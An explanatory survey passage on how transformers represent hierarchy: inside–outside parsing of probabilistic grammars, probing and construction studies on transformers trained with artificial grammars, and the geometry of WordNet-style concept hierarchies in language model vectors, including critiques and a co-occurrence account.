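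The experiment provides evidence that phrase structure affects what a model writes, which a probe cannot do. But it does not show which activations carry that structure or whether they have a tree-like layout. Liu and colleagues regard the study of activations as complementary. ChatGPT's activations are not public, but Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3, whose weights anyone can download, so researchers could compare the trees from its deletions with those from its activations.

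## What transformers trained on a grammar store

Researchers who generate training text from their own grammar know the true tree behind every string. They can also calculate how probable each next word is and how likely any group of words is to form a phrase. This lets them compare a model's activations with the values a correct parser would compute. The strings have no meaning, so a probe cannot rely on words like "drank" and "coffee" going together.

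### Inside and outside probabilities

A parser that knows the rules can work out the probability of a string from the probabilities of its parts. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that the nonterminal A, once fully rewritten, produces exactly words i to j. For a single word, it is the probability of rewriting A as that word. For a longer span, A must first become two symbols, B and C, which divide the words between them at some point k:

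α(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) × α(B, i, k) × α(C, k+1, j), summed over all B and C and all k from i to j − 1

The inside algorithm fills a chart with these values, starting with single words and moving to longer spans, so it computes every value on the right before using it. This is dynamic programming, which solves small problems, saves the answers and combines them.

For "the cat hears a mouse" and the toy grammar from the first section, these are the only entries above zero:

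| Words | Symbol | Inside probability |
|---|---|---|
| the | Det | 0.6 |
| cat | N | 0.5 |
| hears | V | 0.5 |
| hears | VP | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| a | Det | 0.4 |
| mouse | N | 0.5 |
| the cat | NP | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27 |
| a mouse | NP | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18 |
| the cat hears | S | 1.0 × 0.27 × 0.15 = 0.0405 |
| hears a mouse | VP | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.063 |
| the cat hears a mouse | S | 1.0 × 0.27 × 0.063 = 0.01701 |

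The last entry is the probability of the whole string, about 0.017, as before. The chart also has an entry for "The cat hears", which is a complete sentence on its own but not a phrase in the tree of the longer sentence. Its inside probability depends only on those three words, so it does not indicate whether they form a phrase in the longer sentence.

The outside probability β(A, i, j) covers the rest of the string. It is the probability that the grammar produces all the words before i and after j, with A filling the gap. It equals 1 when A is the start symbol and covers the whole string, and the algorithm works down from there. A has a parent B and a sibling C, which can be on either side:

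β(A, i, j) = Σ P(B → C A) × α(C, k, i−1) × β(B, k, j), over all B and C and all k < i
 + Σ P(B → A C) × α(C, j+1, k) × β(B, i, k), over all B and C and all k > j

The noun phrase "a mouse" has a verb phrase as its parent and "hears" as its sibling. The outside probability of "hears a mouse" is 0.27, so the outside probability of "a mouse" is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.0945. Multiplying this by the inside probability of "a mouse", 0.18, gives 0.01701 again, the probability of the whole string. "A mouse" is therefore a noun phrase in every tree the string can have. For "the cat hears" as a sentence, the outside probability is 0, so the product is also 0.

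In an ambiguous string, the product can fall between these extremes. Dividing it by the probability of the string gives the chance that the phrase is in the tree. If the two trees for "Book the dinner flight" are the only ones, "the dinner flight" is a phrase with probability 2.2/(2.2 + 0.61), or about 78%.

### A transformer that runs the algorithm

Outside probabilities also solve the task BERT was trained on, which is to guess a hidden word. The outside probability of a single position does not depend on the word there, so it can be computed when that word is missing. The probability of each candidate word w at position k is then proportional to

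Σ β(A, k, k) × P(A → w), summed over all nonterminals A

If "cat" is hidden in the example, only N has an outside probability above zero, so "cat" and "mouse" each get 0.5. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* that, for any PCFG, no other method can predict better on average. Their theorem gives a reason why training on hidden words might lead a model to parse, but it does not show that a model must parse, since any other way of computing the same probabilities would have an equally low loss.

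They also designed a transformer that runs the inside and outside algorithms. Each word's activation stores the probabilities of the spans that start or end at that word. The first half of the network computes the inside probabilities, and each layer handles spans one word longer than the layer before. An attention head computes a span's probability by linking the span's first and last words and combining their stored probabilities using the rule probabilities. The second half computes the outside probabilities, from long spans to short ones.

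This exact version is enormous, because it needs an attention head for every nonterminal, and a grammar extracted from the Penn Treebank has about 1,600. The researchers therefore kept only the 20 most common phrase symbols and 45 word classes. They then combined the calculations for related symbols, which reduced the number of heads to 15. These are the sizes for a sentence of 25 words:

| Transformer | Layers | Heads per layer | Dimensions |
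|---|---|---|---|
| Exact construction | about 50 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Approximate construction | 51 | 15 | 1,275 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 12 | 768 |

The approximation lowered the F1 of the recovered phrases from 78.8% to 71.3%, still far above the roughly 40% for right-branching trees. The constructed network's width and number of heads are close to BERT's, but it has four times as many layers and replaces the softmax in ordinary attention with a simpler function. The construction shows that a network of roughly this size could parse, but not that training would produce one.

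### What masked models learn from an English-like grammar

Zhao and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models from scratch on text generated by the Penn Treebank grammar, then trained probes to recover the constituency trees. For a model with 12 layers and 12 heads, a linear probe reached an F1 of 71.3%. The same probe scored below 41% on the vectors that enter the first layer. The inside–outside algorithm, which uses the true rules, scored 81.6%. Even a perfect parser makes mistakes on this text because many of the strings are ambiguous.

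The linear probe trained on the artificial text reached an F1 of 64.3% on real sentences from the Penn Treebank, although neither the probe nor the model had been trained on meaningful text. This supports the earlier finding that probes can recover much of a tree without relying on meaning.

A second set of probes looked for the span probabilities themselves. Each probe received the last-layer activations of a span's first and last words. It had to predict how likely the span was to be a phrase, relative to the likeliest span of any length in the sentence. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true values on Penn Treebank sentences, for the model with 12 layers and for one with a single layer:

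| Words in the span | 12 layers, linear probe | 12 layers, small network as probe | 1 layer, small network as probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict hidden words may lead it to approximate the inside–outside algorithm. The activations clearly contain information about span probabilities, although for long spans much of it is not linear. The evidence that the model runs the algorithm is weaker. The construction needs nine layers to compute the inside probabilities alone for a ten-word span, yet a one-layer model reaches a correlation of 0.68 and a three-layer model 0.75, so trained models must be estimating these probabilities by some shorter method.

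### Hidden symbols in long strings

The Penn Treebank grammar is fairly easy for a transformer to learn. Its sentences average 28 tokens, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found in *Physics of Language Models* that a model with only about 100,000 parameters could learn it well. They wanted a language that is hard to parse even for someone who knows the rules, so they designed their own grammars.

Each grammar has seven levels, with the root at the top and the tokens at the bottom. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols from the next level down. In the hardest grammars, each level below the root has only three distinct symbols, so the text contains only the digits 1, 2 and 3. Strings can have up to 3⁶ = 729 tokens and, according to Allen-Zhu and Li, average more than 200.

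With so few symbols, short stretches of text reveal little about the tree. In one grammar, the symbol 7 can produce "3 1 2". The same digits also appear in "3 3 1 2", where 9 produces "3 3" and 8 produces "1 2". A parser has to keep both possibilities open until other parts of the string rule one out.

The researchers trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, to predict the next digit. The models' strings usually followed all the rules, and were too varied for the models to have memorized them. To see whether the models also stored the hidden symbols, the researchers trained a probe to name the ancestor of every token at every level of the tree. For token i, the probe computes

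Gᵢ = Σ wᵣ(i, k) × fᵣ(Eₖ), summed over all positions k and all probe heads r

Here Eₖ is the last-layer activation at position k, and each fᵣ is a linear map that scores every nonterminal. The learned weights w depend only on the positions i and k, not on the tokens, so the probe can use information from the whole string while remaining linear in the activations.

These are its accuracies on the hardest grammar, in percent. "Rotary" is a GPT-2 with a newer method of encoding position, and "fixed attention" is a variant whose heads simply average over windows of earlier tokens. DeBERTa is a relative of BERT trained to fill in hidden tokens.

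| Level of the ancestor | GPT-2 | Rotary | Fixed attention | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| Two above | 97.6 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| Three above | 94.3 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| Four above | 88.4 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Just below the root | 85.9 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

The models were trained without these symbols, but a linear probe can recover most of them. The probe does at least as well on DeBERTa as on the GPT models at the lower levels, but worse near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can often predict a hidden token from the 20 or so tokens around it, so working out the upper levels would do little to improve its predictions. This is consistent with the theorem about masked prediction, which describes the best possible predictions, because a model may get very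 close to them without computing the whole tree.

The probe reads the whole string, including tokens that come after i. A left-to-right model could not have stored all of a token's ancestors at the token itself, because the first few digits of a phrase may not show which symbol produced them. The researchers therefore tested a narrower probe, which reads only the activation at token i or those at adjacent tokens. In the GPT models, this probe identified a phrase's symbol almost perfectly at the phrase's last token. In the toy grammar, this would mean that the activation at "cat" records that "the cat" is a noun phrase. DeBERTa did not store the upper-level symbols at the ends of their phrases.

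Another experiment replaced each digit with a word chosen at random from that digit's own set, much as the category "noun" covers many words. The GPT models encoded each word's set in its embedding, before any attention took place.

### Attention between the ends of phrases

In dynamic programming, a parser has to combine symbols as well as store them. Suppose the symbol b covers tokens 21 to 30, c covers tokens 31 to 40, and a rule says that a can become b c. If the model stores b at token 30 and c at token 40, it must move information from token 30 to token 40 to recognize a.

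Allen-Zhu and Li looked for such links in the attention weights. Much of a model's attention depends on the distance between tokens, so they subtracted the average weight for each distance. The remaining attention was strongest from the end of one phrase to the end of the nearest earlier phrase, including phrases at other levels of the tree. It fell sharply when either position moved by one token.

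They conclude that the models use something like dynamic programming. The attention pattern fits this explanation, but they note that there are exponentially many ways to carry out the same algorithm, so they could not identify which one the models use. They also did not remove these attention links in the experiments described here, so the evidence is correlational.

The heads in the model with fixed attention cannot selectively attend to the ends of phrases, yet the probe recovers its hidden symbols about as well as those of the rotary model. Its predictions are somewhat worse, with an average divergence from the true next-token probabilities of 0.00112, compared with 0.00060 for the rotary model (0 would be perfect). Attention between phrase ends may improve predictions, but a model can store most of the tree without it.

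### Local patterns first, a summary later

The theorem and construction by Zhao and colleagues apply to models that fill in hidden tokens. Zhao and colleagues left models that predict the next token for future work, and *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (ICML 2026) studies these. Transformers trained on text from PCFGs closely matched the true next-token probabilities, and probes found information in them that classical parsing algorithms use. Early layers collected local patterns, and later layers combined these into a compact summary of everything the model needed to predict the next token.

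The paper also constructs a transformer that parses PCFGs with binary rules. Its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the string's length, whereas the construction by Zhao and colleagues needs two more layers for every extra word. The trained models' predictions and activations closely resembled those of the new construction. This makes it a better candidate for what models learn in training than the earlier construction, which requires 50 layers for an ordinary sentence.

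Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar progression in their models. Information about the hidden symbols emerged level by level, both across layers and during training.

### Learning when every string has the same tree

None of this explains how a model learns hidden symbols, which never appear in its training text. The random hierarchy model, a simplified family of grammars, makes this question easier to analyse. Every string has a tree of the same shape, with L levels of rules and s children for each hidden symbol, and only the symbols differ between strings. Each level has v possible symbols, and each hidden symbol has m equally likely rules, which are chosen at random when the grammar is created. No two symbols can produce the same group of children.

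Suppose the hidden symbol X produces "ab" or "cd", and Y produces "ad" or "cb". A single letter doesn't reveal the hidden symbol, because each letter is equally common under X and Y. But given the hidden symbol, the rest of the string doesn't depend on which pair it produced. So over many strings, "ab" and "cd" appear in the same contexts, and "ad" and "cb" share a different set. A learner can use this to group "ab" with "cd" and "ad" with "cb", then treat each group as a new letter and repeat the process one level up.

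The difficulty is that correlations get weaker as symbols get farther apart in the tree. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, calculated how many training strings a learner needs before the useful correlations stand out from chance. To predict the last token using hidden symbols up to level ℓ, counting from the bottom, it needs roughly

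P = v × m^(2ℓ+1) / (1 − f)

where f is the share of all possible groups of children that the grammar uses. With two children per symbol, v = 24 and m = 6, the formula gives about 7,000 strings for the first level, 250,000 for the second and 9 million for the third. Each level takes 36 times as much data as the one before.

The researchers trained small transformers with four attention layers on 16-token strings from this grammar. As predicted, the loss fell in steps. At each step, the model began using a stretch of context twice as long as before.

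They then tested what the activations contained by changing the strings in two ways. The first replaced a hidden symbol with a random one, along with all the tokens below it. The second kept the symbol but chose a new rule for it, which changed the tokens. In the example, this would turn "ab" into "cd". When the model first began to use a hidden symbol, both changes affected its last-layer activations. With more training, the activations remained sensitive to a new symbol but became almost unaffected by a new rule, so they contained the hidden symbol but little information about which tokens expressed it.

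Different strings with the same hidden symbol have nearly the same activation. This structure differs from the tree distances that the structural probe tests for.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, learned the same hierarchy from much less data than transformers. In the example above, each new level would take them only 6 times as much data as the last, because they can apply what they learn about a pair in one position to every other position. Transformers can represent the same hierarchy, but their design makes it harder to learn.

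In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mezard and colleagues (2025) used similar tree-based sequences and controlled how far correlations extended through them. They found evidence that ordinary encoder transformers can approximate the exact inference algorithm for such trees, both to fill in hidden tokens and to identify the root symbol.

### Learning when the trees vary

When the tree is fixed, a token's position determines which tokens it is grouped with, so a learner never has to parse. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) instead let each symbol produce either two or three children, so two neighbouring tokens could be a complete pair, part of a group of three, or the end of one phrase and the start of the next.

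The task is to name the symbol at the root, and the learner sees the correct answer for each training string. Parley and colleagues describe an algorithm that can discover the rules from these examples:

1. For every pair of neighbouring tokens, measure how its presence correlates with each possible root symbol. This gives one vector per pair.
2. Discard the pairs with short vectors. Pairs that share a parent have much stronger correlations with the root than pairs that do not.
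3. Group the remaining vectors by direction. Pairs with the same parent point the same way.
4. Do the same for groups of three, after subtracting the correlations that come from the pairs inside them.
5. Replace each pair or group with its inferred parent and repeat the process at the next level.

Some tokens will match a rule by accident and get a false parent. Parley and colleagues proved that these mistakes become negligible as the vocabulary grows, so that the algorithm recovers the true rules if it has exact statistics. From this, they derived the amount of data needed to measure the correlations:

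P ≈ (p₂²/2)^(1−L) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1)

Here m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-child and three-child rules per symbol, and p₂ is the probability of using a two-child rule. With three levels and a fixed share of all possible rules in use, the amount of data required grows as v⁵, so doubling the vocabulary size v multiplies it by 32.

The researchers conjecture that deep networks learn in a similar way and therefore need similar amounts of data. The prediction held for convolutional networks trained on grammars with little, moderate and severe ambiguity. These networks reached the lowest possible loss even when strings were so ambiguous that the root could not always be determined. The researchers tested transformers only on grammars with little ambiguity and two or three levels, and the results matched the prediction. A network with the parsing chart built into its design followed the same formula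 but needed far less data than the transformer on three-level grammars.

Matching the predicted amount of data is indirect evidence, because a different learning process might depend on the same correlations. Parley and colleagues say that a mathematical account of how gradient descent would carry out these steps is well beyond current theory. They have not yet extended the calculation to next-token prediction, in which the model isn't given the root symbol.

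### Depth, recursion and ambiguity

Most of these grammars have a fixed number of levels, but the toy grammar doesn't because it is recursive. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it is not obvious that it can handle such a language.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer for grammars of limited depth. The number of layers is proportional to the number of levels in the grammar, and the nonterminals of each level have their own subspace of the residual stream, where a linear probe could find them. The proof requires all the rules for a given symbol to have the same length, so it does not cover the grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li. The network also grows with the number of different tree shapes, which can be very large when the trees vary freely.

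Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, consider grammars without a depth limit. They ask whether a transformer can decide if a string of any length belongs to a given language. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for every context-free language, assuming the standard conjecture that two classes of computational problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. They therefore let the transformer repeat some of its layers more times for longer strings, and add blank padding tokens to the input as extra space for intermediate results.

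Their method repeatedly divides the tree into smaller pieces instead of building it one level at a time. Every tree has a node that divides it into pieces no more than half its size. The transformer can check the phrase below that node and the rest of the tree in parallel, then divide each piece again. In "the cat hears a mouse", the pieces might be "a mouse" and a sentence with a gap, "the cat hears ___". An outside probability also describes a tree with one phrase missing. Because the pieces halve each time, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the sentence's length.

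The transformer does not know in advance where to divide the tree, so it has to consider every possibility. This takes a lot of space, but less if the grammar is unambiguous, meaning that no string has more than one tree. A linear grammar, whose rules each contain at most one nonterminal on the right, needs even less. The table leaves out constant factors:

| Type of grammar | Repetitions for N tokens | Padding tokens | Padding when N = 25 |
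|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | log N | N⁶ | 244 million |
| Unambiguous | (log N)² | N³ | 15,625 |
| Unambiguous and linear | log N | N² | 625 |

These figures are upper limits for particular constructions, and a better method might need less. But they suggest why ambiguity could be a problem for real models, and Jerad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transformers struggled to parse ambiguous grammars.

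Their own experiments show how far training can fall short of what is possible. They proved that a transformer with repeated layers can, without padding, perfectly recognize true Boolean formulas written with each operator after its inputs, such as "true false or". After training, the best of five such models was right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ordinary transformer. On palindromes, repeating layers did not help unless they also added padding, and then accuracy rose only from 68% to 72%.

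Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio studied how transformers learn grammars that contain smaller grammars, such as the rules for noun phrases within the rules for sentences. According to Jerad and colleagues' summary, the models learned these smaller grammars in parallel. But transformers learned the lower levels first in the random hierarchy model, so the order of learning may depend on the grammar.

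Transformers trained on artificial grammars can also develop some of the mechanisms that researchers find in ordinary language models. One example is the induction head, a pair of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) reports that training on text from a PCFG reproduced how such mechanisms emerge more faithfully than training on text without a hierarchy.

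A model does not always learn the hierarchy behind its training data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite studies in which a simpler rule, such as one based on word order, also fit the training examples, and neither transformers nor recurrent networks consistently learned the hierarchical rule. The training task also matters. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues trained transformers on five artificial datasets and found that those trained to classify sentences or to turn one sequence into another often failed to generalize hierarchically.

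## Hierarchies of concepts: animals, birds, owls

A tree can also describe how meanings relate. For example, every owl is a bird, and every bird is an animal. WordNet records many thousands of such links. Unlike a parse tree, this tree doesn't change from sentence to sentence, so a model could store it in its fixed word vectors.

### A parent plus a perpendicular step

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model. The final layer produces a vector ℓ for the text so far. The model also has a fixed vector g(y), called an unembedding, for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to

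exp(ℓ · g(y))

where the dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.

They asked what vector could represent a concept such as "animal". Adding it to ℓ should make animal words more likely without affecting unrelated choices, such as whether the text is in English or French. It should also not change the odds of "dog" against "cat", since both are animals. This requires every animal word to have the same inner product with the vector, and all other words to share a lower one, which a shift of the origin can set to zero.

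The same reasoning applies one level down. The difference between the bird vector and the animal vector changes which kind of animal the text is about. Adding the animal vector must not affect that choice, so the two are perpendicular:

bird = animal + (bird − animal), with animal ⊥ (bird − animal)

An owl vector adds another step, owl − bird, perpendicular to both earlier parts. Each narrower concept's vector therefore contains the vectors of the broader concepts and is longer than they are.

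These perpendicular steps resemble a Pythagorean embedding, but the theory allows the steps from "animal" to "bird" and from "animal" to "fish" to meet at any angle, as long as the sibling categories form a simplex (a triangle for three points, a tetrahedron for four, and so on). If "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on one line, moving along it to make "fish" more likely would also change the odds of "mammal" against "bird".

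Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on how we measure angles. Park and colleagues first whiten the unembeddings by subtracting the mean and rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. A matching adjustment to ℓ keeps the model's predictions the same.

### The test on Gemma

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words' inner products with that vector were close to the predicted value, while those of random words were close to zero. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the inner products for the remaining words also fell to about zero, so the original result shows that words in the same category share a direction.

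They then calculated what happens when one adds the vector for a contrast between two categories, such as plant and animal. These are the average changes in log odds for that contrast and for a narrower one:

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change in narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.1 | mammal → reptile | −0.1 |
| fluid → solid | 9.8 | crystal → food | 0.4 |
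| scientist → contestant | 14.4 | athlete → player | −0.2 |

The narrower contrasts hardly change on average, but the odds between individual pairs of words do. For mammals and reptiles the standard deviation is 1.2, so the odds between one mammal and one reptile typically shift by a factor of about three in either direction. These changes depend only on the unembeddings, so they are the same for any text.

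The cosine between a parent's vector and the step to its child was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, as the theory predicts. Verbs gave similar results, as did nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma were not close to zero.

### Joy, sadness and nonsense

An early version of this work won a prize at a 2024 workshop. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* soon challenged it by applying the same code to other lists of words. The vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five "nonsense" categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also gave perpendicular vectors and a neat simplex. The critics later got the same shapes from a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

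Some texts make both "joy" and "sadness" more likely, so the result for those words is less damaging than it looks. The nonsense categories are a bigger problem, and high dimension explains much of their result. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02. Whitening also spreads the vocabulary out evenly, and in a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make all the token vectors almost exactly perpendicular. A simplex is even easier to get. Three random points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and a few random points in 2,048 dimensions will practically never lie in a flat space with too few dimensions for their simplex.

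Near-perpendicularity between a parent and the step to its child needs one more ingredient, which is that the parent's word list includes the child's. Suppose that the parent category is "dog", "sandwich", "France" and "diamond", the child is "dog" and "sandwich", and all four words have perpendicular vectors of length 1. If each category's vector is the average of its words, then

- parent · parent = 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4
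- child · parent = 2 × (1/2) × (1/4) = 1/4

Subtracting gives (child − parent) · parent = 0, so the step from parent to child is exactly perpendicular to the parent, even though the categories are meaningless. Park and colleagues give a general version of this argument in an appendix.

The version of their paper published at ICLR 2025 includes several controls. One replaced each true parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. This control is weak, because subtracting an unrelated vector r from a child leaves −r in the difference. If r and the child vector are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is −0.71 regardless of what the model has learned.

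A better control reduces the overlap between the word lists by drawing a separate 70% sample for each category. With shuffled unembeddings, the cosine then fell to around −0.2, far outside the range of chance in 2,048 dimensions. The calculation with averages predicts similar values, −0.24 for a child with half its parent's words and −0.16 for one with a quarter. With the real unembeddings, the cosine stayed close to zero. Real animal words share a component, so almost any sample of them has nearly the same average, which is not true of unrelated words.

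Sibling categories also show that Gemma's unembeddings contain WordNet's hierarchy. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are similar because both contain the animal component, and siblings become almost perpendicular after shuffling. However, a plot of right angles and triangles is poor evidence for the hierarchy.

### From a city to its country

Each unembedding belongs to the model's output and covers a single token. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the middle layers and names of any length, such as "Babe Ruth". They used hierarchies of locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics, and kept only the links that a model could already pick out in a multiple-choice question.

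Their method approximates the model's own computation from a child to its parent. For "Osaka" and "Japan", it takes the activation s for "Osaka" at one layer and estimates the activation for "Japan" at a later layer as

Ws + b

The matrix W measures how the later activation responds to small changes in s, averaged over eight examples. Each domain and each level of the tree has its own W and b. Running the map backwards turns a parent's activation into a direction among the children's activations. The predicted parent is the one whose direction has the largest inner product with the child's activation.

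The tests used branches of the tree that were absent from training. For example, the researchers fitted the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested them on Asia and Africa. They also edited activations. For "Paris is part of", they would subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany. An edit succeeded if it made "Germany" more probable than "France". These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, with a standard linear classifier for comparison:

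| | Locations | Research topics | People | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parent, learned map | 68 | 52 | 89 | 93 | 72 |
| Correct parent, classifier | 55 | 36 | 63 | 72 | 55 |
| Successful edit, learned map | 67 | 35 | 65 | 57 | 57 |
| Successful edit, classifier | 58 | 20 | 32 | 35 | 28 |

The learned map did better throughout, although the classifier had seen some of the test data. The other three models also had readable hierarchies, but edits worked less reliably in some of them. In Qwen3 14B, the largest, only 12% of edits to organisms succeeded.

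Each level has its own map, so the recovered links do not have to form a consistent tree. The maps placed the Chinese city of Leping in India at one level and in Eastern Asia at the next. They classified a dolphin correctly as a cetacean and then wrongly as a fish. Each edit changes only one link, so the edits do not show whether a model edited to place Cairo in Japan would also place it in Asia.

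Reading and editing worked best with maps of about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the 3,072 to 5,120 in these models. A map fitted to one domain could often find the right parents in another, but edits based on it succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. The features that affect the answer therefore seem to differ between domains such as places and people, even when the same map can be used to read both.

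Sakata and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the hierarchies have a similar shape in every domain. They compared the clusters and loops that the concept directions form in each domain, and found an average distance of 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the concept directions had passed through the learned maps and an averaging step, while the nouns' activations had not.

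### Words that appear together

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simple reason why a model's vectors would reflect a taxonomy: words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. They measured this in English Wikipedia by counting how often two words occur within 16 words of each other, with more weight for closer pairs. For words i and j they computed

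M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words appeared independently. M is 0 for pairs that occur together as often as chance predicts, and its maximum is 2.

On average, M falls roughly exponentially with the number of edges d between the words in WordNet:

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

The average falls by about 71% with each extra edge. The decline also appears among pairs whose nearest common ancestor is at the same depth, so the tendency of close pairs to share more specific categories does not fully explain it.

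Word2vec, an older method much simpler than a language model, gives each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. Training makes the inner product of two word vectors closely approximate M, so if M depends only on tree distance, the whole layout of the vectors does too.

The layout differs from a Pythagorean embedding, however. The squared distance between two words d edges apart is 2f(0) − 2f(d), which is 2.79 for one edge, 3.60 for two, 3.84 for three and 3.91 for four. Because it soon levels off, it separates closely related words from all others but hardly distinguishes distantly related words from unrelated ones.

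### From coarse splits to fine ones

Nava and Wyart then worked out the principal components of such a layout. They illustrate the result with a small taxonomy:

```
             organism
           /          \
       plant          animal
      /     \         /    \
  flower   tree    bird    fish
```

One component gives "bird" the value 1, "fish" the value −1 and every other word 0. We can check that it is a principal component by multiplying it by the table of M values. "Plant" is three edges from both "bird" and "fish", so its result is f(3) − f(3) = 0. The terms cancel in the same way for every word except "bird" and "fish". "Bird" gets f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, and "fish" gets −1.80. The result is the original component multiplied by 1.80, which is what defines a principal component here. The factor 1.80 is its eigenvalue, which measures how much the words spread out along it.

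The proof for larger trees uses the same symmetry. Swapping the two branches below any node leaves all the distances unchanged, so every component can either contrast the two branches below one node or depend only on a word's level in the tree. With the fitted curve, the seven components of this taxonomy are:

| Component | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | levels of the tree, with every word on the same side of zero | 3.47 |
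| 2 | the plant branch from the animal branch | 2.71 |
| 3 and 4 | flower from tree, and bird from fish | 1.80 each |
| 5 | levels of the tree | 1.73 |
| 6 | plant from animal, with the signs reversed for their children | 1.20 |
| 7 | levels of the tree | 1.06 |

The first component mostly reflects what the seven words have in common, because this calculation does not subtract their mean. The broad split comes next, followed by the narrow ones. A contrast between "plant" and "animal" alone would also have an eigenvalue of 1.80. Including their children raises the eigenvalue to 2.71, because words in the same branch appear together more often than words in different branches.

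Nava and Wyart proved that, in any complete binary tree, the main component for a higher split has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a lower split. The same is true of complete trees with any other fixed number of children per node. They treat M as an exact function of distance. Their proof does not cover irregular trees, whose branches cannot simply be swapped, and most of WordNet is irregular.

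Components 3 and 4 have the same eigenvalue, so any rotation of the two is equally valid. One rotation gives a component that puts "flower" and "bird" on one side and "tree" and "fish" on the other. This component is only a mixture of two unrelated splits, but someone who saw it in a plot might look for a trait that flowers share with birds. In real data, small irregularities in the word counts break the tie and can select almost any mixture. A plot of the first two components avoids this problem but puts "flower" and "tree" at the same point.

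Because of this mixing, the researchers compared whole groups of components. They drew binary trees of 15 words from WordNet and measured

g(k) = (1/k) × ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²

where Uₖ contains the top k components of the real vectors and Vₖ those that the theory predicts. The squared size is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The score is 1 if both groups span the same space, and k/15 on average for a random one.

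Word2vec vectors built from the Wikipedia counts scored well above a baseline with shuffled words, for trees across many topics. Gemma-2B's unembeddings did too, with or without whitening, so the pattern does not depend on whitening, which the critics of Park and colleagues objected to. The scores were also higher than when each tree's 15 vectors were shuffled among its nodes. Only 21 categories in the vocabulary had enough descendants for these trees, but most of the 144 categories that could support seven-word trees gave the same result. The match was much weaker for activations in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

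### Does the hierarchy serve a purpose?

Park and colleagues derived perpendicular steps from the requirement that a concept vector change one thing and leave the rest alone. Models might arrange concepts this way because it lets them control each level separately. To test whether that explanation is needed, Nava and Wyart built artificial vectors using only WordNet distances and the fitted curve, then ran Park and colleagues' test with separate 70% samples. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parent, though not exactly, even without noise. The results varied more than Gemma's, but random parents again gave very different values.

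Near-perpendicular steps also appear in the artificial vectors, which belong to no model and serve no purpose, so such steps cannot alone show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchy. They can arise from statistics that a far simpler method can learn. Nava and Wyart write that such organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it."

The second half of that sentence goes further than their evidence for language models. Their theory covers word2vec but not how a transformer learns. They also left out ambiguous words, such as "bat", which a transformer has to interpret from context. Gemma's unembeddings match the predicted pattern, but training to predict the next word could produce the same layout for other reasons.

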